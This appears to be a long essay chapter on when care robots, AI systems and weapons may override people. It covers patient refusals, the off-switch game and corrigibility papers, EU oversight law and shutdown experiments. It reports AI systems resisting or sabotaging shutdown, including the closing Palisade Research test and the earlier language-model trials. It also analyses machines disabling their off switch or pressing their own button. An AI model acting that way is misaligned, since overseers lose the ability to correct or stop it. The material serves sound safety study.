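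### The duty to prevent harm

Sorell's argument covers minor injuries, but some refusals lead to much worse harm. A person with type 1 diabetes who stops taking insulin can die within days. Overriding a single refusal might let her make her own decisions for another thirty years, so even someone who cares mainly about her autonomy has a reason to do it. A nurse who only noted the refusal and went home would fail in her duty, and it is hard to see why a robot doing the same job should be held to a lower standard.

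Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing robots that do no harm* that medical professionals may give a task to a robot only if they reasonably believe the robot won't violate the duties they would have if they did the task themselves. For example, if a nurse would have to get help for a patient slipping into a coma, her robot must get help too.

But the same principle protects the patient who refuses. A nurse who may not force insulin on a competent patient may not have a robot do it for her. Hutler and colleagues also distinguish between causing harm and allowing it. The medical rule "do no harm" forbids a robot to cause harm directly but may permit it to allow harm. If the robot pins down a frail woman and breaks her wrist, it has caused that injury, whereas if she falls ill from a missed dose, it has allowed the harm. The rule therefore supports leaving her alone more than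 forcing the drug on her. The argument for force has to rest on a separate duty to help people, which a competent person's refusal normally overrides.

### Judging capacity in dementia

The duty to help is strongest when a patient can't understand what she is refusing. A caregiver in Zhong and Schmiedel's study said that safety has to come first, and that some residents shouldn't walk back from therapy alone because they can't assess the danger. Few people would object to this soft paternalism in principle, but it is hard to decide which residents it applies to.

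Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks the capacity to make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate her choice. The test applies to one decision at one time. A woman with dementia may be able to refuse a vitamin tablet but unable to grasp what will happen without insulin, and she may grasp it at breakfast but not at bedtime. A diagnosis in her records therefore doesn't settle whether the robot should accept tonight's refusal. The Act also states that an unwise decision doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity.

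A robot could ask a patient who refuses her tablets what they are for and what might happen if she doesn't take them. But a patient who struggles to find words might fail this test even though she understands. Someone who doesn't understand might still pass if she can keep up polite conversation, with answers like "Oh, I know all about that, dear." If the robot asked only patients who refused, it would also never test a confused patient who takes whatever it offers.

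If the robot wrongly accepts a refusal, a nurse can often offer the dose again an hour later, but nobody can take back a drug given by force. The robot should therefore pass on what the patient said and leave the judgement to someone trained to make it.

A patient can make that judgement easier by deciding in advance. In the early stages of dementia, she might ask her carers to give her insulin even if she later refuses it while confused. This tells them what she wanted when she could still think it through. But someone still has to establish that she is confused now and hasn't changed her mind.

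### Critical and non-critical medicine

The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a small Nao robot to weigh the risk of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy. According to AZoRobotics, the robot let the patient refuse if the risk was low, as with a painkiller.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, propose a more general method. People such as doctors, carers and patients decide which value should come first, and the robot only carries out their decision. The researchers ask them to choose as if they didn't know which person in the situation they would be, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. The researchers then draw a "decision ladder", which goes up from the first signal (a dose is due) to the conflicting goals and back down to the robot's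 action. Finally, they write rules of the form "when A then B unless C". The "unless" part is called a defeater, and designers can add more defeaters as they find exceptions.

Their example has four rules for what a robot should do when someone refuses medicine.

| Medicine | Example | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and urgent | Insulin or an inhaler | Gives it and calls for support immediately |
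| Critical but less urgent | An antibiotic | Waits two hours, then gives it and calls for support |
| Not critical | Vitamins | Doesn't give it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical, refused ten times in a row | Vitamins | Calls for support and restarts the count |

Suppose a woman refuses a vitamin tablet on Monday. The robot classifies it as non-critical, puts it away, records one refusal and offers her another on Tuesday. If she keeps refusing, it calls for support at the tenth refusal. This is close to what Sorell recommends, except that the robot eventually alerts someone.

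Suppose a patient with diabetes refuses her morning insulin. The robot classifies the drug as critical and the need as urgent, so preventing harm takes priority over her autonomy. It has to give her the injection and call for support within one minute.

The second result is hard to defend. The rules don't depend on whether she is competent, so the robot would inject her even if she fully understood the risk. She might also have a good medical reason to refuse. If she has already injected herself or hasn't eaten, the injection could make her blood sugar dangerously low. One minute is too short for anyone to arrive and check. Force may not work in the other example, since an inhaler does little for someone who won't breathe in.

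Designers could fix much of this with the method's own tools. Under a better rule, a robot whose patient refuses critical medicine would call for support and withhold the medicine unless a clinician has found that she lacks capacity and has authorised that dose. With insulin, there is usually time to follow this rule.

Translating the rules into code also introduced errors. The plain-English antibiotic rule applies when urgency is moderate or low, and it requires the robot to wait two hours before overriding a refusal. The coded version applies only when urgency is low, and it requires the robot to give the drug within two hours. A robot running this code could override the refusal after five minutes, and it would treat a moderately urgent antibiotic like insulin. The people who approve the rules should therefore also test how the robot behaves when it follows them.

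Townsend and colleagues present these choices as an illustration and don't claim that they are morally correct. They leave interviews with doctors, carers and other stakeholders to future work. The method's main advantage is that it puts the choices in writing, so a patient or nurse can object to them before the robot is used.

### The alcoholic's beer

A care robot also has to choose between a person's wishes and her health when it decides whether to withhold something she wants. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her a drink.

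The poll drew 325 responses. More than three quarters said that the robot should bring Emma the drink at least sometimes if she owned the robot, but fewer than half said so if somebody else owned it. The results were similar for Jack, a severely obese man who asks for junk food after a stroke. Yet when the pollsters asked directly whether ownership should matter, people were evenly split.

They were right to hesitate. A hospital can reasonably refuse to let its robot serve alcohol, just as it can tell its nurses not to. But owning the robot gives the hospital no authority over what Emma drinks in her own home, and if a neighbour brings her a bottle of wine, the robot should not take it away. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* describes an entry in a home-robot competition that banned alcohol deliveries when the mother was out. That rule makes sense in a house with children,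 but not for Emma, who is an adult.

Emma's claim to the drink is still weaker than a patient's claim to refuse tablets, because she is asking for the robot's help, while the patient is asking it to leave her body alone. Emma's frailty reduces the difference, since she depends on the robot for her drink, as Sally does for her tea. Slavkovik and colleagues call the beer example a "clash of autonomy" and rank it among the robot refusals that are most acceptable for a person to dispute. Under their rules, Emma would get her drink if she insisted and accepted liability.

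Refusing may not be safe either. Sudden withdrawal can cause seizures and even death in heavy drinkers, so a robot that refused Emma alcohol on its own initiative could put her in hospital. One respondent suggested that the patient and the doctor should program the robot together. While Emma was sober, they could agree on a gradual reduction in her drinking and decide what the robot should do when she asked for more.

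## The off-switch game: when a robot does better by deferring

A care robot that passes a patient's refusal on to a nurse is deferring to someone whose judgement is more reliable than its own. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small mathematical model to work out when a robot does better by leaving a decision to the person it serves. Much of the later theory about whether machines will let people stop them starts from this model.

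### Acting, asking and switching off

Suppose Sally's robot finds a pile of old newspapers on her floor and could throw them out. Let u be the value to Sally, by her own standards, of throwing them out, where leaving them alone is worth 0. Sally knows u, but the robot can only assign probabilities to its possible values. The robot has three options.

| The robot's choice | Result if Sally would say yes | Result if she would say no |
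|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | u | u |
| Ask and do what she decides | u | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting covers anything that bypasses Sally, including disabling the off switch. If the robot asks and she says no, she has in effect switched it off.

Acting is worth E[u], the mean of u over the robot's probabilities, and switching off is worth 0. Without asking, the robot can expect at most max(E[u], 0), the larger of the two. If it asks and Sally judges perfectly, she says yes when u is positive and no when u is negative, so she gets the larger of u and 0. Asking is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)] on average.

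Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

So asking is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that u could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose the robot assigns a 90% chance to Sally being glad to be rid of the papers, worth +10, and a 10% chance to her keeping them for a reason, which makes losing them worth −20. Acting yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Asking yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The extra 2 comes from the one case in ten in which she saves papers she wanted.

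Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Sally's "no" is informative because it depends on u. The robot would learn nothing about the newspapers from being knocked out by lightning, so it has no similar reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

The proof needs all of these assumptions:

- The robot's only goal is to maximise Sally's utility.
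- Sally knows u and says yes exactly when u is not negative, and the robot knows this about her.
- The robot hears her answer correctly and abides by it.
- Asking is free, takes no time and doesn't change what she wants.
- There is a single decision about a single action, and her answer is the robot's only source of information about u.
- The robot chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

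Several of these are demanding. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that getting an AI system to pursue a human's utility at all is a difficult open problem. Asking is also rarely without some loss. In the newspaper example, it is worth doing only if the loss is less than 2, and an F-16 with 1.5 seconds left has no time to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. If Sally's robot could find out about the papers by reading her letters, her veto would be less useful to it.

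*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the last assumption. Designers might reasonably want a robot that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a robot sometimes does better by its own standards if it avoids information, because the information could mislead it. Neth adds that the theorem about free information also requires the robot to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and that certainty is unjustified for a physical machine that can malfunction.

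### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose Sally gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. She approves a good clear-out with probability 1 − e, which contributes 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 = 9 − 9e. She approves a bad one with probability e, which subtracts 0.1 × e × 20 = 2e. Asking now yields 9 − 11e. Acting without asking still yields 7, so it is better once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%.

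*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula with separate error rates for good and bad actions. Applied to the newspapers, the formula shows that only wrong refusals can make asking worse than acting. If Sally said yes to everything, the result would be 7, the same as if the robot had never asked. If she never approved a bad clear-out but refused more than 22% of the good ones, acting without asking would be better.

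The threshold also depends on the stakes and on the robot's confidence.

| Robot's probability that Sally would be glad | Value if she wouldn't | Acting yields | Asking yields | Acting wins once e exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −20 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 90% | −90 | 0 | 9 − 18e | 50% |
| 99% | −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

When acting is worth nothing on average, the robot gains by asking anyone who is right more than half the time. When it is nearly sure whether to act, it gains only by asking someone who is nearly always right, and a robot that is certain has no reason to ask a person who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns from the choices of a person who has trouble telling similar options apart. The robot has no reason to leave its off switch working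 unless it is uncertain about the person's utility.

Even a robot that asks may gain very little from it. Neth discusses a digital assistant that is 90% sure its owner would like an expensive hotel, with the booking's possible values to the owner spread evenly from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant had just over a 1% chance of mistaking a "yes" for a "no" or the reverse, it would do better to book without asking.

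A fixed error rate is unrealistic, because people are more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the person says yes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means more random answers. With β = 5, Sally would approve 88% of good clear-outs and only 2% of bad ones, so asking would yield about 7.9, still more than acting. With β = 10, asking would yield about 6.3, which is less than acting.

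If the robot's belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the person's chance of saying yes rises with u, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to ask when it is unsure and her answer depends on the actual stakes. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random.

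A toddler's corrections are close to random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They consider it irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child couldn't tell whether it was driving badly. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot as unsure as possible. In simulations by the same researchers, robots deferred more but achieved less when they were less certain than their evidence warranted, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from.

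### What the 18% threshold permits

If the robot's probabilities are right and Sally errs more than 18% of the time on this question, she will be better off on average if it doesn't ask. This conclusion is narrow, and it does not entitle a robot to override everyone who is wrong 20% of the time.

The error rate has to be specific to the decision in question. Sally may forget half her appointments and still know which newspapers she is keeping. In the model, her answer counts only as evidence of what would be good for her. But a patient who refuses her tablets is exercising a right to decide, and she would still have that right if she were wrong a third of the time.

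A designer could try to include this right by penalizing the robot for bypassing Sally. With a penalty of 3, acting on the newspapers would be worth only 4, and asking would be better until Sally's error rate reached about 45%. But this still treats her authority as something a large enough benefit could outweigh, which a defender of personal autonomy denies.

The calculation counts only one person's utility, so it can't settle cases such as drunk driving, in which other people bear much of the risk. It also doesn't distinguish disabling the off switch, which leaves Sally no control, from throwing out papers while she can still shout "stop". Even when asking isn't worth the trouble, the robot may have no good reason to disable the switch.

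### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the original game's assumption that the person knows everything relevant. In its example, an AI assistant has obtained code to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

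| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best policy, then, the assistant runs code without asking the human half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her goal.

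Garber and colleagues prove that if either party knows everything the other knows, that party can make all the decisions without loss. When each knows something the other doesn't, the results are less intuitive. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the human knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask her. If she knows the whole number, it should ask less often. Her extra knowledge lets the pair avoid the worst combination and no others, but only if the assistant runs one type of code without consulting her.

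If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, she would approve only the two compatible combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and always asking would be best again. A robot that can report everything it has observed therefore has much less reason to act alone than a guide dog, which can't explain what it has seen. But the report has to be complete. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which adding one possible message changes the assistant's best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

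### Robots that infer what people want

Sally's robot may also have learned a lot about her from the orders she has given over the years. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and uses them to estimate what the person cares about. The robot then acts on that estimate, even if the latest order was different.

Such a robot can do better than an obedient one because people's orders contain mistakes. An obedient robot carries out every mistaken order, while a robot that pools many orders can average out the mistakes. If someone has ordered black coffee every morning for a month and then presses the adjacent button for hot chocolate, the robot can guess that their finger slipped.

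Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as an obedient one. The best robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person, so any advantage over the obedient robot comes from disobeying.

They then simulated such robots. Each round had ten possible actions with ten features each, and the person's preferences were weights on those features. The inferring robot earned more than an obedient one, and it obeyed less as it learned. Its advantage was eventually largest with people who made many mistakes, but it took longer to learn what those people wanted.

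The results changed when the robot's model left out features that mattered to the person. Suppose Sally tells her robot to bring the tea by the longer route because her grandson is asleep beside the shorter one. The robot's model assumes she dislikes delay and spilt tea but does not include noise. The longer route is slower and makes spills more likely, so the model favours the shorter route however she weighs delay against spills, and the robot takes the tea past the sleeping child. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had just followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still ended up with the full advantage. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

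Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect the problem. The robot always obeys the first ten orders, and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to the ordered action. If the estimates fail this check too often, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This check improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

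*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) formalizes Gabriel's point that the same behaviour can fit different goals. It proves that a robot can remain unsure of a person's goal even if her choices are perfectly rational.

In the long term, Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently when to obey. They recommend that robots err towards obedience until the robots have much better models of people.

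### A confident robot with the wrong model

In all these models, the robot decides whether to defer using its own estimates, including its estimate of how reliable the person is. Suppose the true chance that Sally would be glad to lose the newspapers is 90%, but the robot puts it at 99%, and she answers wrongly 5% of the time. By the robot's figures, acting yields 9.7 and asking about 9.4, so it throws the papers out. By the true figures, acting yields 7 and asking 8.45. The robot would make the same mistake if it had the right probability but believed Sally erred 25% of the time, since it would then value asking at only 6.25, less than the 7 from acting.

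MCAS, which repeatedly overrode pilots who were right because of one broken sensor, had this fault in a much simpler form.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that uncertainty about a person's preferences doesn't prevent this. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the broader framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot pursues a goal that only the human knows. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe action's 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it.

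The faulty robot is uncertain about what the human wants, as it should be according to the off-switch game, but every possibility it considers favours the same action, so an order to shut down can't change its decision. The robot is faulty in 5% of cases, and the human then loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since she can never gain more than 2, she can expect a net loss no matter what she orders.

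Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown command raises the human's expected result to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid situations in which she can give the command. Carey also shows that the ten-order check could fail if a robot's software confuses shutting down with carrying on. It will then record every shutdown order as an order to carry on, so its model will seem to predict the human perfectly, and the robot will ignore her once the trial period ends.

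Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, and they advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. The advice is sound, but people most need an off switch when designers have failed to follow it. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system. The module should be simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, and the system should have no incentive to remove it.

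### Corrigibility that doesn't depend on the robot's estimates

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already looked for a machine that would accept correction even if its designers had given it the wrong goals. A corrigible machine, in their sense, accepts correction and shutdown, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and stays correctable as it changes itself or builds other machines.

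A machine can usually achieve more of its goal, right or wrong, if it keeps running, so it has an incentive to avoid being switched off. Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about the goal is enough to remove this incentive. A machine whose task was to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

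One approach is to give the machine one goal for normal operation and another, to shut down safely, for when someone presses the shutdown button. If shutting down scores too low, the machine has a reason to keep people away from the button. Scoring it too high gives the machine a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

A technique called utility indifference adjusts the machine's scores so that its expected total is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The machine then shuts down on command, and it won't give up any of its score to change the chance of a press. But Soares and colleagues found serious faults. Because the machine gains nothing from being able to be shut down, it makes no effort to preserve that ability. If it wrote software for construction machinery, it would leave out the stop command whenever this saved a little time.

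The other fault is that the adjustment can give the machine a reason to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the machine if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. The machine could build an arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the machine gets 10, and the adjustment would credit it with 10 after tails too. The machine would therefore build the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands.

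Safe shutdown is also hard to define, since a machine that instantly stopped controlling a crane could kill someone. Soares and colleagues left the problem open, and *Human Control* (2023) reports that no algorithm developed by then met all of their criteria.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) suspects that researchers have overstated how hard the problem is. He discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to stop anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes what the agent has reason to do. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found, but drops it when he asks. Likewise, an urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason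 to comply. This is a good reply for well-designed agents, but Carey's faulty robot would not treat the request as evidence.

Experiments give Thorstad some support. He describes a test of 13 language models in which three kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of trials despite a warning that they were about to be shut down. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply with the shutdown instruction, the resistance disappeared, so at least some of the resistance seems to have come from unclear instructions.

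Thorstad also warns that designing machines to accept shutdown can make them less useful. One research group trained simple agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they would have no reason to resist being stopped. Thorstad considers a game in which such an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins in the extra time. The agent chooses between the short run and the long one at random, however many coins the long run offers.

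The approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does not rely on the robot's estimate of the person. Nayebi proves that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all the criteria for corrigibility in every setting, and instead gives the robot five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Gains on a lower goal cannot make up for losses on a higher one, so the robot asks whenever it can, however unreliable it believes the person to be.

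In the newspaper example, if Sally really was wrong 30% of the time, asking would yield 5.7 and acting 7, so Nayebi's rule would leave her 1.3 worse off. But the rule would also make the overconfident robot that wrongly valued acting at 9.7 ask, which would leave her 1.45 better off. The rule does more good than harm if robots misjudge people often enough, and designers have little evidence yet on how often they do.

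Nayebi's guarantees have limits. A corrigible machine can still do more harm than good, so the proof that people benefit on average also assumes that the human switches it off whenever she should. If an attacker can rewrite the machine, no general procedure can determine whether the altered version will ever resist correction. Like Asimov's Second Law, a rule of always deferring doesn't rank the people a robot might defer to, so a car following it could defer to a toddler in the back seat as readily as to her parents.

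## Human oversight: who can stop or overrule the machine

A robot that always defers to people must still be able to identify which people to defer to, and those people need a working way to stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, is the best-known attempt to guarantee such a way. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk.

### What an overseer must be able to do

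Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that overseers must be able to do. Suppose a surgeon is overseeing a robot that stitches a wound by itself. She must be able to:

1. understand what the robot can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults;
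2. stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which is called automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing what it means when the robot displays 80% confidence in a stitch;
4. decide not to use the robot, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or interrupt the robot with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

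The term "safe state" leaves the designer a lot of discretion. A robot that stopped with its needle halfway through an artery could do more harm than one that withdrew the needle first. But a designer could also count finishing the whole wound as moving to a safe state, and then the surgeon could not interrupt the robot.

The overseer is not necessarily the person the robot affects. Another article of the Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a patient who is awake under local anaesthetic tells the robot to stop, Article 14 gives him no power to stop it. His right to refuse treatment comes from medical law, and he has to rely on the surgeon to press the stop button.

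Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the stop rule also doesn't settle when someone may use it, how to deal with a system that evades it, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Perez surveyed forty sets of AI rules from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again.

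### Which robots the rule covers, and when

Article 14 doesn't yet bind any robot maker. Its requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the changes were in force. The dates in this table come from the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

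| Kind of system | How Article 14 applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Through new rules to be added to machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Through their own safety laws, whose future rules must take it into account | No single date |
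| Purely military systems | Not at all | |

A surgical robot already on the market in August 2028 will be exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. If the maker intended it for public authorities, however, it has to comply by August 2030.

Article 14 therefore doesn't apply directly to most of the machines that overrule people. The 2026 amendments added factory and warehouse robots to this group to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* objects that AI now performs safety functions that mechanical guards or people used to perform, so its failure can kill. The amendments require the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and whether workers lose any protection depends on how faithfully it does that.

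### What machinery law adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is more specific about physical control. It replaces a 2006 directive and, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes weapons, road vehicles, aircraft and many household appliances, so it might not cover the robot that brings Sally her tea.

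Most machines within its scope need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. The stop control must take priority over the start controls, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command. Releasing the emergency stop must not by itself restart the machine. Where an immediate halt isn't enough, the emergency stop can also trigger a protective movement, such as opening a press to free a trapped hand.

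For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, the regulation creates the role of supervisor, a person who watches from a distance but not necessarily all the time. The supervisor must receive an alert when a situation needs attention. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but not control it in any other way. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function isn't active.

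The supervisor can give these orders only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera. Read literally, this rule covers even the order to stop, so a supervisor whose camera failed could neither see the forklift nor stop it. A sensible manufacturer would make the forklift stop automatically when the picture is lost.

A worker standing next to the forklift has less protection than the supervisor. The regulation's section on stopping, which covers emergency stops, doesn't apply to a machine's travel. An autonomous machine must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. The worker may therefore have to rely on its sensors, and isn't guaranteed a button to stop it driving towards him.

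### Whether a machine may overrule its operator in an emergency

Neither law forbids this, and the Machinery Regulation sometimes requires it. If the supervisor tells the forklift to start while someone is in its way, the forklift must still carry out its safety functions. The regulation also requires that, where there is a significant risk of a vehicle rolling over and crushing the driver on board, the vehicle must not be able to move unless he has fastened his restraint. This is hard paternalism toward a driver who knows the risk, though it also protects his employer and co-workers from the consequences of an accident.

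Under these rules, a stop command from either the person or the machine's safety system usually overrides a command to go. This works well for a forklift or a factory arm, which is generally safest when it isn't moving, but badly for a robot lifting a patient out of bed, because stopping halfway could endanger the patient.

Article 14 seems to allow a machine to act first in an emergency. Suppose the surgical robot detects sudden bleeding and clamps the vessel while the surgeon is steering the robot elsewhere. The article doesn't prohibit this, and the abilities it gives the surgeon apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". But she must be able to override the robot or stop it afterwards, much as an F-16 pilot can end an automatic recovery. A robot that ignored her stop command because it calculated that she was wrong would be very hard to reconcile with the article. No court has tested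 this reading, since the article doesn't apply yet.

### Armed robots

Weapons are the hardest case because the person at risk is usually the target, who hasn't consented and has no stop button. The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

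The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most of them need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. American officials have explained that the meaning of "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire within seconds, so the captain exercises her judgement when she decides to switch it on.

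Supporters consider this flexibility realistic, since a missile would hit the ship while the operator was considering each shot. Critics reply that a standard with no minimum can permit almost no human oversight. The directive does set some firmer limits. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or request further instructions. But the directive is internal policy, which the department can rewrite without Congress, and the 2023 version lets a senior official waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

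In *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, Gros, Tessier and Pichevin (2012) considered letting authority move between the operator and the robot. Authority might pass to the robot if stress or strong emotion was impairing the operator's judgement.

The case for this starts from how people behave in war. Frightened or vengeful soldiers sometimes kill civilians, while a robot wouldn't seek revenge and needn't shoot first to protect itself. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has made a similar argument, cites a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers surveyed in Iraq agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

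Stress is poor evidence that an operator is making a mistake. Her pulse may be racing because she has just noticed a child beside the target. If the robot mistook her hesitation for impairment and overrode her, it would exclude the one person who had seen the problem. The robot would also have to judge better than she does at that moment, including whether a man with a rifle is attacking or surrendering. If it then killed the wrong person, she could hardly be held responsible for a shot she could not prevent.

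Both sets of arguments are sound, but they support different transfers of authority. The evidence about angry soldiers is a reason to let the robot withhold fire until a second officer confirms the order. It does not support letting the robot fire against the operator's wishes. A mistaken refusal can also lead to deaths if the target was about to attack, but the officer can correct it within moments, whereas a mistaken killing is irreversible.

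### Declining a task and resisting correction

Language models now control some robots. Their developers allow them to refuse orders but not to resist being stopped. Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude ranks accepting such correction above the model's other ethical commitments when they conflict.

One argument for having AI models accept human correction is that training is imprecise, so a model might have bad values without anyone, including the model, knowing it. If a model with bad values accepts correction, people can repair the damage. If its values are good, little is lost, because its overseers will only occasionally stop it from doing something valuable. A model with good values that resisted correction might do no harm, but only because its developers had been lucky.

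OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, reaches a similar position by limiting the model's goals. In the versions OpenAI published in 2025, the model may decline requests that break the Spec's rules, but it may not pursue aims of its own, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. Nor may it appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. When the model works independently for a long time, it needs an agreed scope with a time limit, and it must stop at that limit unless someone renews the permission.

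The main objection is that people with bad intentions also give shutdown orders. A model that never resists would let a criminal switch it off in the middle of a rescue. Askell and Carlsmith accept that their rule will sometimes prevent the right action, and that the loss may not be small. To reduce this loss somewhat, they say Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or that its official overseers are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, it should not deceive anyone or resist shutdown.

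This trade-off is reasonable for software that mostly writes text, since stopping rarely injures anyone. For a robot, doing nothing can have serious consequences. A robot holding a heavy beam above a worker can't just stop helping, and if it refuses an order to let go, it is also resisting the person who gave the order. Its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do with the beam when someone tells it to stop.

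### Tests of whether AI systems accept being stopped

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In 2025, it gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown so they could finish.

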